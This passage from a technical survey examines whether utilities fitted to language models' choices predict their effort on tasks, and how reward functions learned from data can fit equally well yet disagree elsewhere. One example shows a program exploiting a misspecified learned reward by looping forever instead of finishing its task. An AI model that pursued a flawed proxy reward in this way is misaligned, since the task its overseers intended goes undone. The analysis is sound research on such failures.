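After fitting the utilities, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferred outcomes act as incentives. They asked each of the seven models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, they ran the task once with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without knowing which outcome had been promised for each.

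More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in ties. Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time. The table compares this with the results of other changes to the prompt.

| Entry written with | Compared with | Win rate for the first entry | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high-utility outcome | A low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| A high-utility outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
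| Direct urging to do well | No urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" | "You are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

For each of the 28 combinations of model and task, Zhou and Ackerman checked whether the win rate was reliably above 50%. It was in 25 combinations with direct urging, 10 with the "world-class" prompt and none with high-utility outcomes. The zero is weak evidence of no effect, because with about 138 decided comparisons per combination and a strict correction for running 28 tests, a win rate would have had to reach roughly 63% to count as reliably above 50%. The overall interval is more informative. It is consistent with an advantage of three or four percentage points, but not with one close to the size of the effect of urging.

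The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Urging the models improved their entries, so they could have written better ones. For example, urging made incident reports about 66 words longer, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words. Letting the models reason first made no difference on the essays. The models solved 57.7% of a set of programming problems with a high-utility outcome, 59.5% with a low-utility one and 57.3% with none.

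The win rate also did not rise steadily with the gap in utility. It was highest, at 57.3%, in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps, but the overall trend was indistinguishable from zero. Very large gaps may still have an effect. Zhou and Ackerman say they did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

### Values without incentives

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. Their results support this for the quality of written work. It is harder to say whether the utilities are values in any sense.

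Many of the high-utility outcomes saved far more lives than the low-utility ones. If the lack of extra effort shows that a model doesn't value what it ranks highly, it also shows that the model doesn't value saving 1,000 people more than saving one. So we can't use the result to dismiss the preferences between nationalities while keeping the apparently sensible preference for saving more people. Someone could dismiss both and say that the model has no values at all.

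Values also don't always affect effort. A surgeon may like some patients more than others and still operate on all of them with equal care. Developers train language models to do good work for everyone, so even a model with strong preferences might write equally well for any sponsor. It might also treat the sponsor as fictional. The models wrote poorer entries when the stated outcome was harmful, which shows that a stated consequence can affect the work. But the researchers chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the poorer entries could reflect a learned reaction to alarming text instead of a judgment about consequences.

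The surgeon comparison only helps if the preferences also show up elsewhere, as a surgeon's might in friendships or donations. Mazeika and colleagues claimed that utilities increasingly guide what models do. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Critics objected that no painting was at risk and the model had no reason to think otherwise. The lead author replied that what a language model says is effectively what it does. That is true of a model giving advice, but less so of one that controls a budget or writes software. Either way, the painting question closely resembles the forced choices used to fit the utilities.

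According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but that the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences from standard questionnaires with those inferred from play in strategic games. The questionnaires made the models look more concerned about their partner's payoff and much more concerned about the environment than the games did.

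Fitted utilities therefore seem to predict a model's behaviour best on tasks that also ask it to evaluate something. On a behaviourist view of preference, that may be enough to say that the model has preferences of a limited kind, but it doesn't show that the model will pursue the outcomes it rates highly while doing other work. The link to donation advice could still matter, because biased advice can misdirect money even if the model has no motive for giving it.

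## When does the choice among equally good reward functions matter?

Under a test from Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity about the reward function is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that would have produced the same data leads to the same answer to the analyst's question. If even one leads to a different answer, more data of the same kind cannot settle the question.

The utilities (2, 1, 0), (100, 1, 0) and (2, 1.99, 0), for example, all fit a chooser that always prefers A to B and B to C. All three put A first, so a developer who only wants to show users the best answer can use any of them. But they differ on whether B is better than a coin toss between A and C.

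If two reward functions imply the same data, they also imply the same value for anything an analyst could calculate from those data, so better processing cannot fix this kind of failure.

### The best behaviour and the nearly best

Learned reward functions are most often used to find the best behaviour in the environment where the data came from. Most kinds of data narrow down the reward function enough for this. Noisy comparisons of full trajectories, for example, leave potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable steps undetermined, and neither affects which behaviour is best.

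Noiseless comparisons are the exception because they reveal only the order of the outcomes. That order is enough when the chooser controls the outcome, because the best behaviour is then whatever leads to the top-ranked one. When outcomes are random, it also matters how much better one outcome is than another. In the earlier example, an even gamble between a prize and a loss of 10 was better than a safe 0 when the prize was 11 but not when it was 9, yet a noiseless chooser ranks the outcomes in the same order in both cases.

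Passing the test guarantees only that the best behaviour is right, and learning programs often stop at something slightly worse. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show how much this can matter in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*. They consider an observer who knows the rewards but not the person's attitude to risk, and must infer a utility function over total reward from the person's behaviour. They prove that two utility functions can both make the observed behaviour optimal, even though a policy that is almost optimal under one falls at least 1 short of the optimum under the other. Utility in their model runs from 0 to the number of steps in the task, so this is a large loss in a short task.

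Suppose someone takes a guaranteed $50 over a 25% chance of $100. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 100, the gamble has an expected utility of 25, so any utility above 25 for the $50 fits the choice. If the $50 has a utility of 26, the gamble is only 1 point worse, and an assistant that settles for nearly the best option might accept it. If the $50 has a utility of 95, accepting the gamble would lose the person 70 points.

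Both utilities give the same best option at the original odds, but they give different ones if the chance of winning rises to 50%. The gamble is then worth 50, so a person with the first utility should take it and a person with the second should refuse. Lazzati and Metelli prove that once the probabilities or the rewards change, two utilities that fitted the original behaviour may have no optimal policy in common. An observer who only wants to imitate the person in the original setting can avoid the problem by copying the choices directly, without estimating a utility.

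### A step that was impossible in training

Changing the environment can also make new steps possible. In the earlier example, the path runs from a start through s1 to the end, with a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward function gives 0 for reaching s1 and 10 for finishing, so the complete path has a return of 9. A learned function that gives 9 for reaching s1 and 0 for finishing assigns the path the same return.

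Now someone opens a way back from s1 to the start. This step was impossible in training, so no comparison restricts its reward. Suppose that its true reward is 0 and that the learned function also happens to give it 0. Going round and round then collects 9 on every arrival at s1:

9 + 0.9² × 9 + 0.9⁴ × 9 + … = 9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 47.4

A program that maximises the learned reward will loop forever, because the learned reward is 47.4 for looping and 9 for finishing. The true reward for looping is 0.

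Looping can beat finishing because the training data did not constrain the reward for the return step, and any value above −8.1 makes looping better. Potential shaping does not cause this problem. On the steps in the training data, the learned function is the true one shaped with a potential of 10 at s1. Applying the same shaping to the return step would subtract 10 for leaving s1, setting the reward for going back at 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. Each lap would then be worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and finishing would still be best.

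Whether it is safe to guess a reward of 0 for an unseen step depends on the rewards around it, even though 0 looks neutral. If the analyst had learned the true rewards for the original steps, looping would have been worthwhile only if the reward for the step back were above 1.9, so a guess of 0 would have done no harm. A difference between reward functions that had no effect in training can therefore determine whether the program finishes the task in the new environment. In practice, the guess usually comes from a neural network, which scores an unfamiliar step by its resemblance to familiar ones.

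### The same steps with different probabilities

A learned reward can fail in a new environment even when actions lead to the same possible states as before, because the probabilities of reaching those states may differ. Engineers often train robots in simulators that only approximate the real world, for example. Skalse and colleagues study rewards learned from observed behaviour in one environment and used in another. They prove that whatever average reward we choose for each action whose probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the original behaviour perfectly and gives those actions exactly the chosen averages in the new environment.

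The proof needs only two equations for each action. Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability in training, and that its average reward there is 5. In the new environment it leads to x 60% of the time. The rewards for the two outcomes must satisfy

0.5 × r(x) + 0.5 × r(y) = 5

0.6 × r(x) + 0.4 × r(y) = any chosen number

Because the two sets of probabilities differ, these equations always have a solution. All the reward functions in the table imply the same behaviour in training.

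| Reward if x follows | Reward if y follows | Average in training | Average in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 480 | −470 | 5 | 100 |
| −520 | 530 | 5 | −100 |

The theorem assumes that a reward may depend on the next state. If it can depend only on the current state and the action, the two rewards must be equal and only the top row remains. The theorem also does not apply to comparisons by raters who see which state occurred. It describes a worst case, in which very large rewards magnify the effect of a small change in probability. If the analyst knows that every reward lies between 0 and 10, the average in the new environment must lie between 4 and 6.

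A learned reward can still be unsafe to transfer even if it does not depend on the next state. Rawat and Rust point out that rewards that depend only on the state and the action can be equivalent in one environment and predict different behaviour in another. Such a reward includes shaping as an average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities in the original environment. With a potential of 10 at s1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an action that reaches s1 half the time receives a credit of 4.5. If the probability of reaching s1 falls to 10%, the correct credit is 0.9, but the learned reward still includes 4.5. Shaping avoids this problem and stays harmless in every environment if it is recalculated for each next state.

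Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant. One method learned a reward that depended on how the ant's body worked during training, and the ant failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. Another method estimated the reward and the shaping potential separately, and with that reward the ant learned to crawl on its remaining legs. The second method's mathematical guarantee covers only environments without randomness and rewards that depend on the state alone.

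Observing the same person in several environments helps identify the reward function more than collecting another kind of data in the same environment, since most kinds of data leave similar features of the function undetermined. According to Rawat and Rust, two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities can identify the rewards up to a constant. Lazzati and Metelli prove a similar result for attitudes to risk, but it requires knowing the person's optimal behaviour in every possible environment, and no one could collect that data.

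### Training a new program on an old reward

With limited data, a learned reward can fail even in the environment where it was learned. Researchers often train a program and its reward model together. A rater compares clips of the program's behaviour, and the researchers use the comparisons to update the reward model. They then train the program on the new reward before it produces more clips. Afterwards, they usually judge the reward model by how well that program performs.

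McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, used a stricter test. They froze the reward model, trained a new program on it from scratch, and scored that program by the true reward. They could do this because they simulated the raters using the Bradley-Terry model with a known reward function. Any failure therefore could not be due to a wrong model of how raters choose.

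They first used HalfCheetah, a standard simulation of a running robot. They gave the original program between 1 million and 8 million steps of practice and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of practice, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new programs on each function. With more practice, the original programs performed better, but the new programs trained on the learned rewards performed worse.

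McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons were responsible. A program with 8 million steps of practice mostly ran well, so the raters rarely compared bad clips with mediocre ones. A new program starts out running badly, which is where the reward model had the least information. The programs with 1 million steps had produced a much wider range of clips. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately, and a program can also fail because a reward is hard to learn from by trial and error.

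In a second experiment, the researchers avoided that difficulty by calculating the new program's policy directly from the learned reward, so poor policy learning could not explain a failure. The environment was a small grid with an inside room and an outside room, joined by a doorway, and the true reward was for staying inside. Some of the new policies did substantially better than the original programs, but almost as many did substantially worse, and some earned close to nothing. The original programs had mostly stayed inside, so few comparisons involved the outside room, and the neural networks sometimes gave squares there a higher reward than any square inside. Averaging five reward models removed the failures in this environment.

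In the grid, training the original program for longer did not noticeably increase the failures, so the HalfCheetah result may not generalize. Both environments were also much simpler than the tasks developers now use reward models for. Still, the experiments show that a program's success is weak evidence for the reward function it was trained with. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's reward cannot train a new program, the method has learned a policy, and the reward only helped during training.

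*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* is more recent and shows policies diverging in the same way. The researchers trained 100 neural networks to imitate an expert taxi driver who completes five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. Eighty-two behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. The researchers then gave five of those 82 longer tasks and calculated the exact probability that each would complete every job.

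| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

The longer tasks were possible, since an optimal policy completes even ten jobs every time. But the number of completed jobs is one of the networks' inputs, so a seventh job gave them a value that never appeared in training. These networks were trained to imitate an expert directly and had no reward function, so the table is not evidence of how often reward models diverge. It shows, however, that even a perfect match in training can leave behaviour in other situations almost entirely undetermined.

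### Which "what if" questions have an answer?

Economists usually estimate rewards to predict how people would respond to a change, such as a new subsidy. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) treat such a prediction as identified if every reward function that fits the existing choices implies the same new behaviour.

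The path through s1 shows why some predictions pass and others fail. At s1, the chooser can finish or give up, and finishing is worth 10 more under every shaped version of the reward function. Compare a bonus of 5 points for finishing with a 50% increase in whatever the reward for finishing already is. (For a negative reward, the increase makes it 50% more negative.)

| Potential of s1 | Reward for finishing | Reward for giving up | Advantage of finishing after a 5-point bonus | Advantage of finishing after a 50% increase |
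|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | 15 | 10 |
| 20 | −10 | −20 | 15 | 5 |
| −10 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 40 | −30 | −40 | 15 | −5 |

The effect of the fixed bonus is the same in every row, so the analyst can predict it without knowing which row is true. The effect of the percentage increase depends on the row, and in the last row the chooser would switch to giving up. The analyst can also predict how a bus manager would respond if replacing an engine cost a fixed amount more, but not if it cost 10% more, because the manager's choices do not reveal what 10% of the cost is. The fixed amount has to be in the same units as the rewards, however, so to predict the effect of a subsidy in dollars, the analyst also has to know how much a dollar is worth in those units.

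Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a general condition. Write r_a for the list of rewards that action a earns in each state, and r_J for the rewards of a reference action J. The rewards that fit the data are those that satisfy

r_a = M_a r_J + b_a

for every other action a. The matrix M_a depends only on the discount factor and the transition probabilities, and b_a depends on the observed choices as well. The data leave r_J free. Now suppose a new policy changes each r_a to H_a r_a + g_a, where the matrix H_a rescales the rewards and g_a is a fixed addition. The new behaviour is identified if and only if

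H_a M_a = M′_a H_J

for every action a other than J, where M′_a is the matrix M_a recalculated with the new transition probabilities.

The addition g_a does not appear in this condition, so fixed bonuses and taxes don't affect whether it holds. If they are the only change, both sides equal M_a. If the rewards of action a rise by 50% while those of J stay the same, the condition requires 1.5 M_a to equal M_a, which is impossible. If only the transition probabilities change, it requires the old and new matrices to be equal, which they generally are not. The condition doesn't involve the unknown rewards, so an analyst can check it before estimating them.

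Removing an option from the menu is also safe, because it doesn't change how the remaining rewards relate to each other. Economists have used this kind of prediction to study when people would retire without social security. Giving one group the rewards of another, as some studies of racial gaps in the labour market have done, is safe only in special cases. Each group's reward function has its own undetermined potentials, and the swap mixes them. Assumptions about the mathematical form of the rewards can identify more predictions if the assumptions are correct. Even then, a policy's effect on people's behaviour may be identified while its effect on their welfare is not.

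Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated firms that decide whether to enter or leave a market. To estimate such a model, an analyst has to assume a value, often zero, for the entry cost, the running costs or the scrap value that a firm recovers on leaving. Wrongly setting the running costs to zero makes the firms' profits look too high, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values also have to be too high to explain why more firms don't enter and stay. The model still fits the firms' choices perfectly. But when the analyst uses it to predict the effect of a subsidy that covers a percentage of the entry cost, the firms in the model find it profitable to enter and leave repeatedly.

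Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested a model of American farmland that Scott published in 2013. Landowners in the model decide whether to plant crops and bear a cost when they change the use of a field. Scott set some of these costs to zero because there was little evidence about them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on farmland prices, which reflect the value of owning a field if certain assumptions about the land market hold, and the data contradicted Scott's assumption of zero costs. Both versions of the model predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in the returns from crops. Their predictions differ for an increase in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause, and in some cases they differ even on whether it would increase or reduce the amount of cropland.

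## How can a set of good reward functions be reported instead of one?

When the functions that fit the data disagree about something important, an analyst can report the whole set instead of picking one. Fisher and colleagues recommended this for the Rashomon set of prediction models. The same idea works for utilities and rewards, but the analyst also has to state the choice model and the normalisation.

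### An example with two weights

Suppose an editor compares articles that have scores from 0 to 4 for accuracy and for clarity. The analyst assumes that an article's utility is

u = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × clarity

and wants to know w, the weight on accuracy. The editor chooses an article scoring (3, 1), meaning 3 for accuracy and 1 for clarity, over one scoring (1, 2). For the formula to agree, 3w + (1 − w) must exceed w + 2(1 − w), so w must be above 1/3. The editor also chooses (1, 3) over (2, 1), so w must be below 2/3.

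Every weight in between fits both choices and ranks (3, 3) above (0, 4). The (3, 3) article always has a utility of 3, while the other has 4(1 − w), which stays below 2.67 for these weights. This ranking can't be determined from the scores alone, because each article is better on one feature and a weight below 1/4 would reverse the order. But the choices don't show which feature matters more, because weights of 0.4 and 0.6 fit equally well.

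| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| State the model class | Weighted sums of the two scores, with neither weight negative |
| State the choice model | The editor always picks the article with the higher utility |
| State the normalisation | The weights sum to 1, and each is a weight per point |
| Set the error margin | Zero, so a function must reproduce both choices |
| Find or sample the functions that qualify | Solving the two inequalities gives every w between 1/3 and 2/3 |
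| Report what they all agree on | (3, 3) is better than (0, 4), and a point of accuracy is worth between half a point and two points of clarity |
| Report the range of what they don't | The weight on accuracy runs from 0.33 to 0.67, and either of (2, 1) and (1, 2) could be better |

The units belong in the report because they affect the weights. If the analyst recorded accuracy in half points, every accuracy score would double, and the fitting weights on accuracy would run from 0.2 to 0.5. A reader might take that as evidence that clarity matters more, even though the editor's choices have not changed. The conclusion about (3, 3) and (0, 4) does not depend on the units.

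### Necessary and possible preferences

In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) developed this kind of report into a method for helping people rank options, now called robust ordinal regression. An earlier method picked one of the value functions that fit a person's comparisons, which they considered arbitrary. Their method keeps every function that fits. One option is necessarily preferred to another if all of these functions rank it at least as high, and possibly preferred if at least one does.

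A computer can check this without listing the functions, by using linear programming to find the smallest and largest differences in value that the person's choices allow. For (3, 3) against (0, 4), the difference lies between 1/3 and 5/3, so the preference is necessary. For (2, 1) against (1, 2), it lies between −1/3 and 1/3, so each article is possibly preferred to the other.

Before the person answers any questions, an option is necessarily preferred to another only if it is at least as good on every criterion. Each informative answer adds necessary preferences and removes possible ones. Necessary preferences are transitive, so if A is necessarily preferred to B and B to C, then A is necessarily preferred to C. This doesn't always hold for possible preferences, because two of them may hold only under different weights. For example, with half points allowed, (0, 4) is possibly preferred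 to (4, 1.5), and (4, 1.5) is possibly preferred to (3, 3), but no compatible function prefers (0, 4) to (3, 3).

Sometimes no function fits all of the person's answers, because the person made a mistake, changed their mind or used a criterion that the analyst left out. The analyst can then use Greco and colleagues' method to look for the smallest group of answers whose removal would restore a fit, and the person decides whether to withdraw them. The analyst can instead allow a limited total error, much like the margin of a Rashomon set. Some of the person's stated preferences will then no longer be necessary, because some of the accepted functions will violate them.

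The person can also start with the comparisons they are most sure of and add others in order of confidence. The report can then show which conclusions follow from those first comparisons alone.

Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024) explain in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* that decision aiding assumes people's preferences "do not pre-exist in their minds" and that the process helps to construct them. On that view, the set may leave the comparison between (2, 1) and (1, 2) open because the editor has not settled it, and asking the editor to choose could create a preference instead of uncovering one. Machine learning usually treats such an open comparison as missing data.

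### Feasible reward sets

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from observed behaviour. Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021 that it should return the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, write the condition as

J(observed behaviour, r) = J(best behaviour, r)

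where J is the average total reward under the reward function r. If the observed person is imperfect, the analyst can instead require the shortfall to lie within a known range.

Estimating this set takes a lot of data. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower limit on the number of observations any method needs and showed that a simple sampling method comes close to that limit. When there are many states, doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the observations needed. Halving the tolerated error also quadruples them, and doubling the length of the task multiplies them by eight.

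For tasks such as driving, where the number of states is huge or infinite, Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can learn the set of good reward functions efficiently without further assumptions. They instead estimate how far the observed behaviour falls short of optimal under any proposed reward function. An analyst can then test whether a particular reward function belongs to the set without having to list the whole set. If a modest number of known features describe the rewards and the environment, the amount of data required depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

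The shortfall also measures how closely a reward fits the observed behavior. Suppose a commuter takes a 31-minute route when the fastest takes 30 minutes and the slowest 90. A reward for arriving quickly has a shortfall of 1 minute, while a reward for staying on the road has a shortfall of 59. The feasible set for an optimal commuter excludes both, as though they were equally bad explanations. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) makes this argument for a graded measure.

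Normalisation matters here too, because multiplying every reward by 0.01 also multiplies the shortfall by 0.01. Any reward function therefore passes a fixed threshold if the analyst shrinks it enough. A reward of zero for everything always passes, because it makes every behaviour optimal. If the feasible set includes this reward function, the set cannot support any claim that the person strictly prefers one thing to another. To support such claims, the analyst has to fix the scale and rule out complete indifference, and should report both choices.

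### A range for one quantity

Fisher and colleagues' method, model class reliance, gives the smallest and largest factors by which scrambling a variable multiplies a good model's error. Their COMPAS study used records of 3,373 defendants and kept models whose error was within about 10% of a reference model's.

| Variables scrambled | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
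|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Judging by the reference model alone, race and sex seem to hardly matter. The range across good models supports a more cautious conclusion, because some good models use neither, while in others scrambling them raises the error by 56%. Every good model relies on the other three variables more than any good model relies on race and sex, although the sampling intervals overlap slightly.

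An analyst could do the same with reward models for a chatbot by scrambling the lengths of the answers. If longer answers also contain more facts, a good model could rely on either feature, so the range for length would be wide. Fisher and colleagues suggest handling such correlations by scrambling a variable only among cases that match on the others. Scrambling lengths among answers with the same number of facts would show how much a model relies on length itself.

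### Posteriors and ensembles

The methods so far identify which functions qualify but not how likely each one is. Bayesian analysis adds those probabilities. The analyst starts with a prior, which gives each function a probability before any choices are seen, and uses the choices to update it into a posterior. If all weights are equally likely under the prior, the editor's two error-free choices produce a posterior spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The posterior probability that a point of accuracy is worth more than a point of clarity is then 50%.

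That figure depends on the prior. An analyst who records accuracy in half points and also starts with an even spread of weights gets 56% from the same two choices. But both analysts are certain that (3, 3) is better than (0, 4), because every weight consistent with those choices implies it. More data usually brings analysts with different priors closer to agreement, except on questions the data can never settle. For example, a posterior over potential shaping, fitted to comparisons of full trajectories from one start, reflects only the analyst's assumptions about the potentials.

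A posterior also becomes hard to compute when the utility function can have any shape. According to Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, this is why most Bayesian work has a finite number of outcomes. An option that takes less computation is an ensemble, a collection of separately fitted functions whose disagreements indicate what is uncertain.

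The reward functions in an ensemble may also rank answers differently because the ensemble represents people with different preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues build such ensembles in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of its reward functions that score one answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer that answer. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, then 60% of the functions should score A higher. In a posterior about one person, the same 60% would mean that the analyst is unsure which answer that person prefers. More data should reduce that uncertainty, but it won't remove disagreement among annotators.

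A small ensemble of reward functions can represent a large population fairly well. Halpern and colleagues prove that the required size depends on the tolerated error, not on the number of annotators. If we could copy the reward functions of 25 randomly chosen annotators, we could estimate the share of all annotators who prefer one response to another with an average squared error of at most 0.01, which means a typical error of at most ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding an ensemble that matches these shares exactly is computationally hard even for a single question, so they add reward models one at a time, training each on the errors that remain.

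The members of such an ensemble do not represent real groups of annotators. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair of three answers, A, B and C. Half might rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, so that B is nobody's favourite. Or half might rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, so that B is the favourite of half. An ensemble built on either set of rankings would be perfectly calibrated.

Halpern and colleagues also assume that each annotator has a fixed ranking. If 100 people with identical values each choose the better answer 73% of the time, about 27% of the functions in a calibrated ensemble will score the worse answer higher, although that ranking matches nobody's values. Recording who gave each answer, and asking some people the same question twice, would help separate noise from disagreement.

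Slowinski, Mousseau and colleagues (2012) separate individual uncertainty from group disagreement in a version of robust ordinal regression for groups. The method first determines which conclusions are necessary or possible for each person, then identifies the group members for whom a given conclusion holds.

### Narrowing the set

A good next question divides the remaining functions. In the example, asking the editor to choose between (2, 1) and (1, 2) would cut the range of weights in half, because the answer depends on whether w is above or below 0.5. Five error-free answers to questions chosen this way would shrink the range from 0.33 to about 0.01. Asking about (3, 3) and (0, 4) would not narrow it, though an unexpected answer would show that the model is wrong. Chen and Liu describe research that designs questions by this principle for several features at once.

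Other questions help when comparisons alone cannot. Reward models that give each answer a mean and a standard deviation are not identified from comparisons, as we have seen, and Fang and colleagues solve this with rating anchors. Besides comparing answers, raters judge each one against two fixed thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "good". If the thresholds are τ₁ and τ₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the normal-curve scores for the shares of ratings above each, then

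standard deviation = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = τ₁ + standard deviation × z₁

The thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are set at 0 and 1. If 84% of ratings put an answer above "acceptable" and 50% put it above "good", z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. If 69% of ratings put another answer above "acceptable" and 50% put it above "good", its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2.

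The analyst chose the numbers 0 and 1, so the unit is still a convention. The method also requires "good" to mean the same thing for every answer. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the threshold labels came from existing reward models and language-model judges. Labels like these fix the scale to that of the model that produced them, and any bias in that model passes into the new one.

For rewards assigned to single steps, comparing fragments and observing the same person in varied environments both narrow the set, as we have seen. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that observing a less skilled person also narrows it, if the analyst knows roughly how much worse that person does. Suppose an expert takes route A and a trainee takes route B. The expert's choice shows only that A is at least as good as B. If the analyst also knows that the trainee's route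 scores at most 2 points less than the expert's, A's lead must be between 0 and 2 points, which rules out reward functions that give it a lead of 50. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends the approach to cases with several imperfect people and no expert.

When an analyst combines sources, only the reward functions that fit all of them remain, so it is best to combine sources that leave different ambiguities. For example, adding comparisons of trajectory fragments to comparisons of full trajectories would remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, but adding lotteries would not. If no function fits every source, at least one of the assumed choice models is wrong or the class of reward functions is too narrow, which the analyst might not have discovered from one source.

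### Is the set just a product of the analyst's choices?

One objection to reporting a set is that the margin is arbitrary. To see how much the margin matters, suppose the editor is noisy and, in unlimited data, makes each of the two original choices 73.1% of the time. Suppose also that the log-odds of a choice equal twice the difference in utility. The best-fitting weight is then 0.5.

| Extra error allowed | Weights on accuracy that qualify |
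|---|---|
| 1% | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 5% | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.37 to 0.63 |

The range depends a lot on the margin, but some conclusions do not. A function ranks (0, 4) above (3, 3) only if its weight is below 0.25, which gives an error at least 37% above the lowest. Predicting every choice by tossing a coin gives an error only 19% above the lowest. The ranking of (3, 3) above (0, 4) therefore holds at any margin an analyst could defend, whereas "accuracy matters more than clarity" is undecided at every margin above zero. An analyst can avoid relying on a single margin by reporting the margin at which each conclusion first fails.

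It also helps to say what the margin is for. If it allows for limited data, it should shrink as data accumulate. With 100 answers to each of the two questions, the usual 95% interval for the weight would be about 0.45 to 0.55, and with 10,000 answers to each, about 0.495 to 0.505. If the margin allows for a choice model that is only roughly right, more data is no reason to reduce it.

A more serious problem is that the conclusions depend on the model class. In the error-free example, a weighted sum gives each extra point of clarity the same value. Greco and colleagues assume only that a higher score is never worse. In that wider class, a clarity score of 3 could be worth 0.1 and a score of 4 worth 0.8, with an accuracy score of 3 worth 0.2. With suitable values for the lower scores, this function fits both of the editor's choices, yet it gives (3, 3) a value of 0.3 and (0, 4) a value of 0.8.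 The editor's choices therefore no longer settle which of the two is better, although every weighted sum that fit them ranked (3, 3) higher. They still support the weaker conclusion that (4, 1) is better than (1, 2), because the editor chose (3, 1) over (1, 2) and (4, 1) is at least as good as (3, 1).

Fisher and colleagues had the same problem. The upper limit of 3.61 in the COMPAS study was the highest reliance that any model in their class could have, good or bad, so COMPAS might rely on age and prior offences even more. They also ran simulations that fitted straight-line models to curved data. Their intervals were still dependable at moderate curvature, where ordinary intervals had begun to fail, but both failed at strong curvature. Larger samples generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. An analyst can repeat the report with a wider class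 to see which conclusions remain, but no class is wide enough to rule out every mistake.

The extra caution made Fisher and colleagues' intervals about two to four times as wide as ordinary ones. Sets this wide are sometimes uninformative, and reporting them then shows that the data cannot answer the question. But some conclusions can be definite even when one quantity has a wide range. The editor's preference for (3, 3) over (0, 4) is certain within the class, even though the weight on accuracy can be anywhere in a third of its possible range.

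A set can also look narrower than it is when the analyst only samples it. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how to allocate scarce resources. If 25 qualified applicants compete for 10 places, there are over 3.2 million equally good ways to fill them. In a healthcare case study, models sampled from the Rashomon set produced an unrepresentative selection of the equally good allocations and missed many of the less discriminatory ones, partly because models trained on the same data can share a bias against the same qualified people. Similarly, agreement among five reward models trained from different random starts is weaker evidence than a linear program's proof that every function in the class agrees.

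### Acting on a set

A system that recommends an article has to pick one even when the data only narrow the weights to a range. If every reward function in the set ranks the same article first, the system can recommend that one. If the functions disagree about the top article, it needs a rule for choosing.

The simplest rule is to convert the functions to a common scale and average them. In the example, this gives a weight of 0.5, which is a reasonable basis for a decision but doesn't show that the editor values accuracy and clarity equally. When an ensemble represents different people, the average may suit nobody. Halpern and colleagues instead suggest showing users several answers or one consensus answer, matching the reward function to the user, or sampling functions in proportion to their weights.

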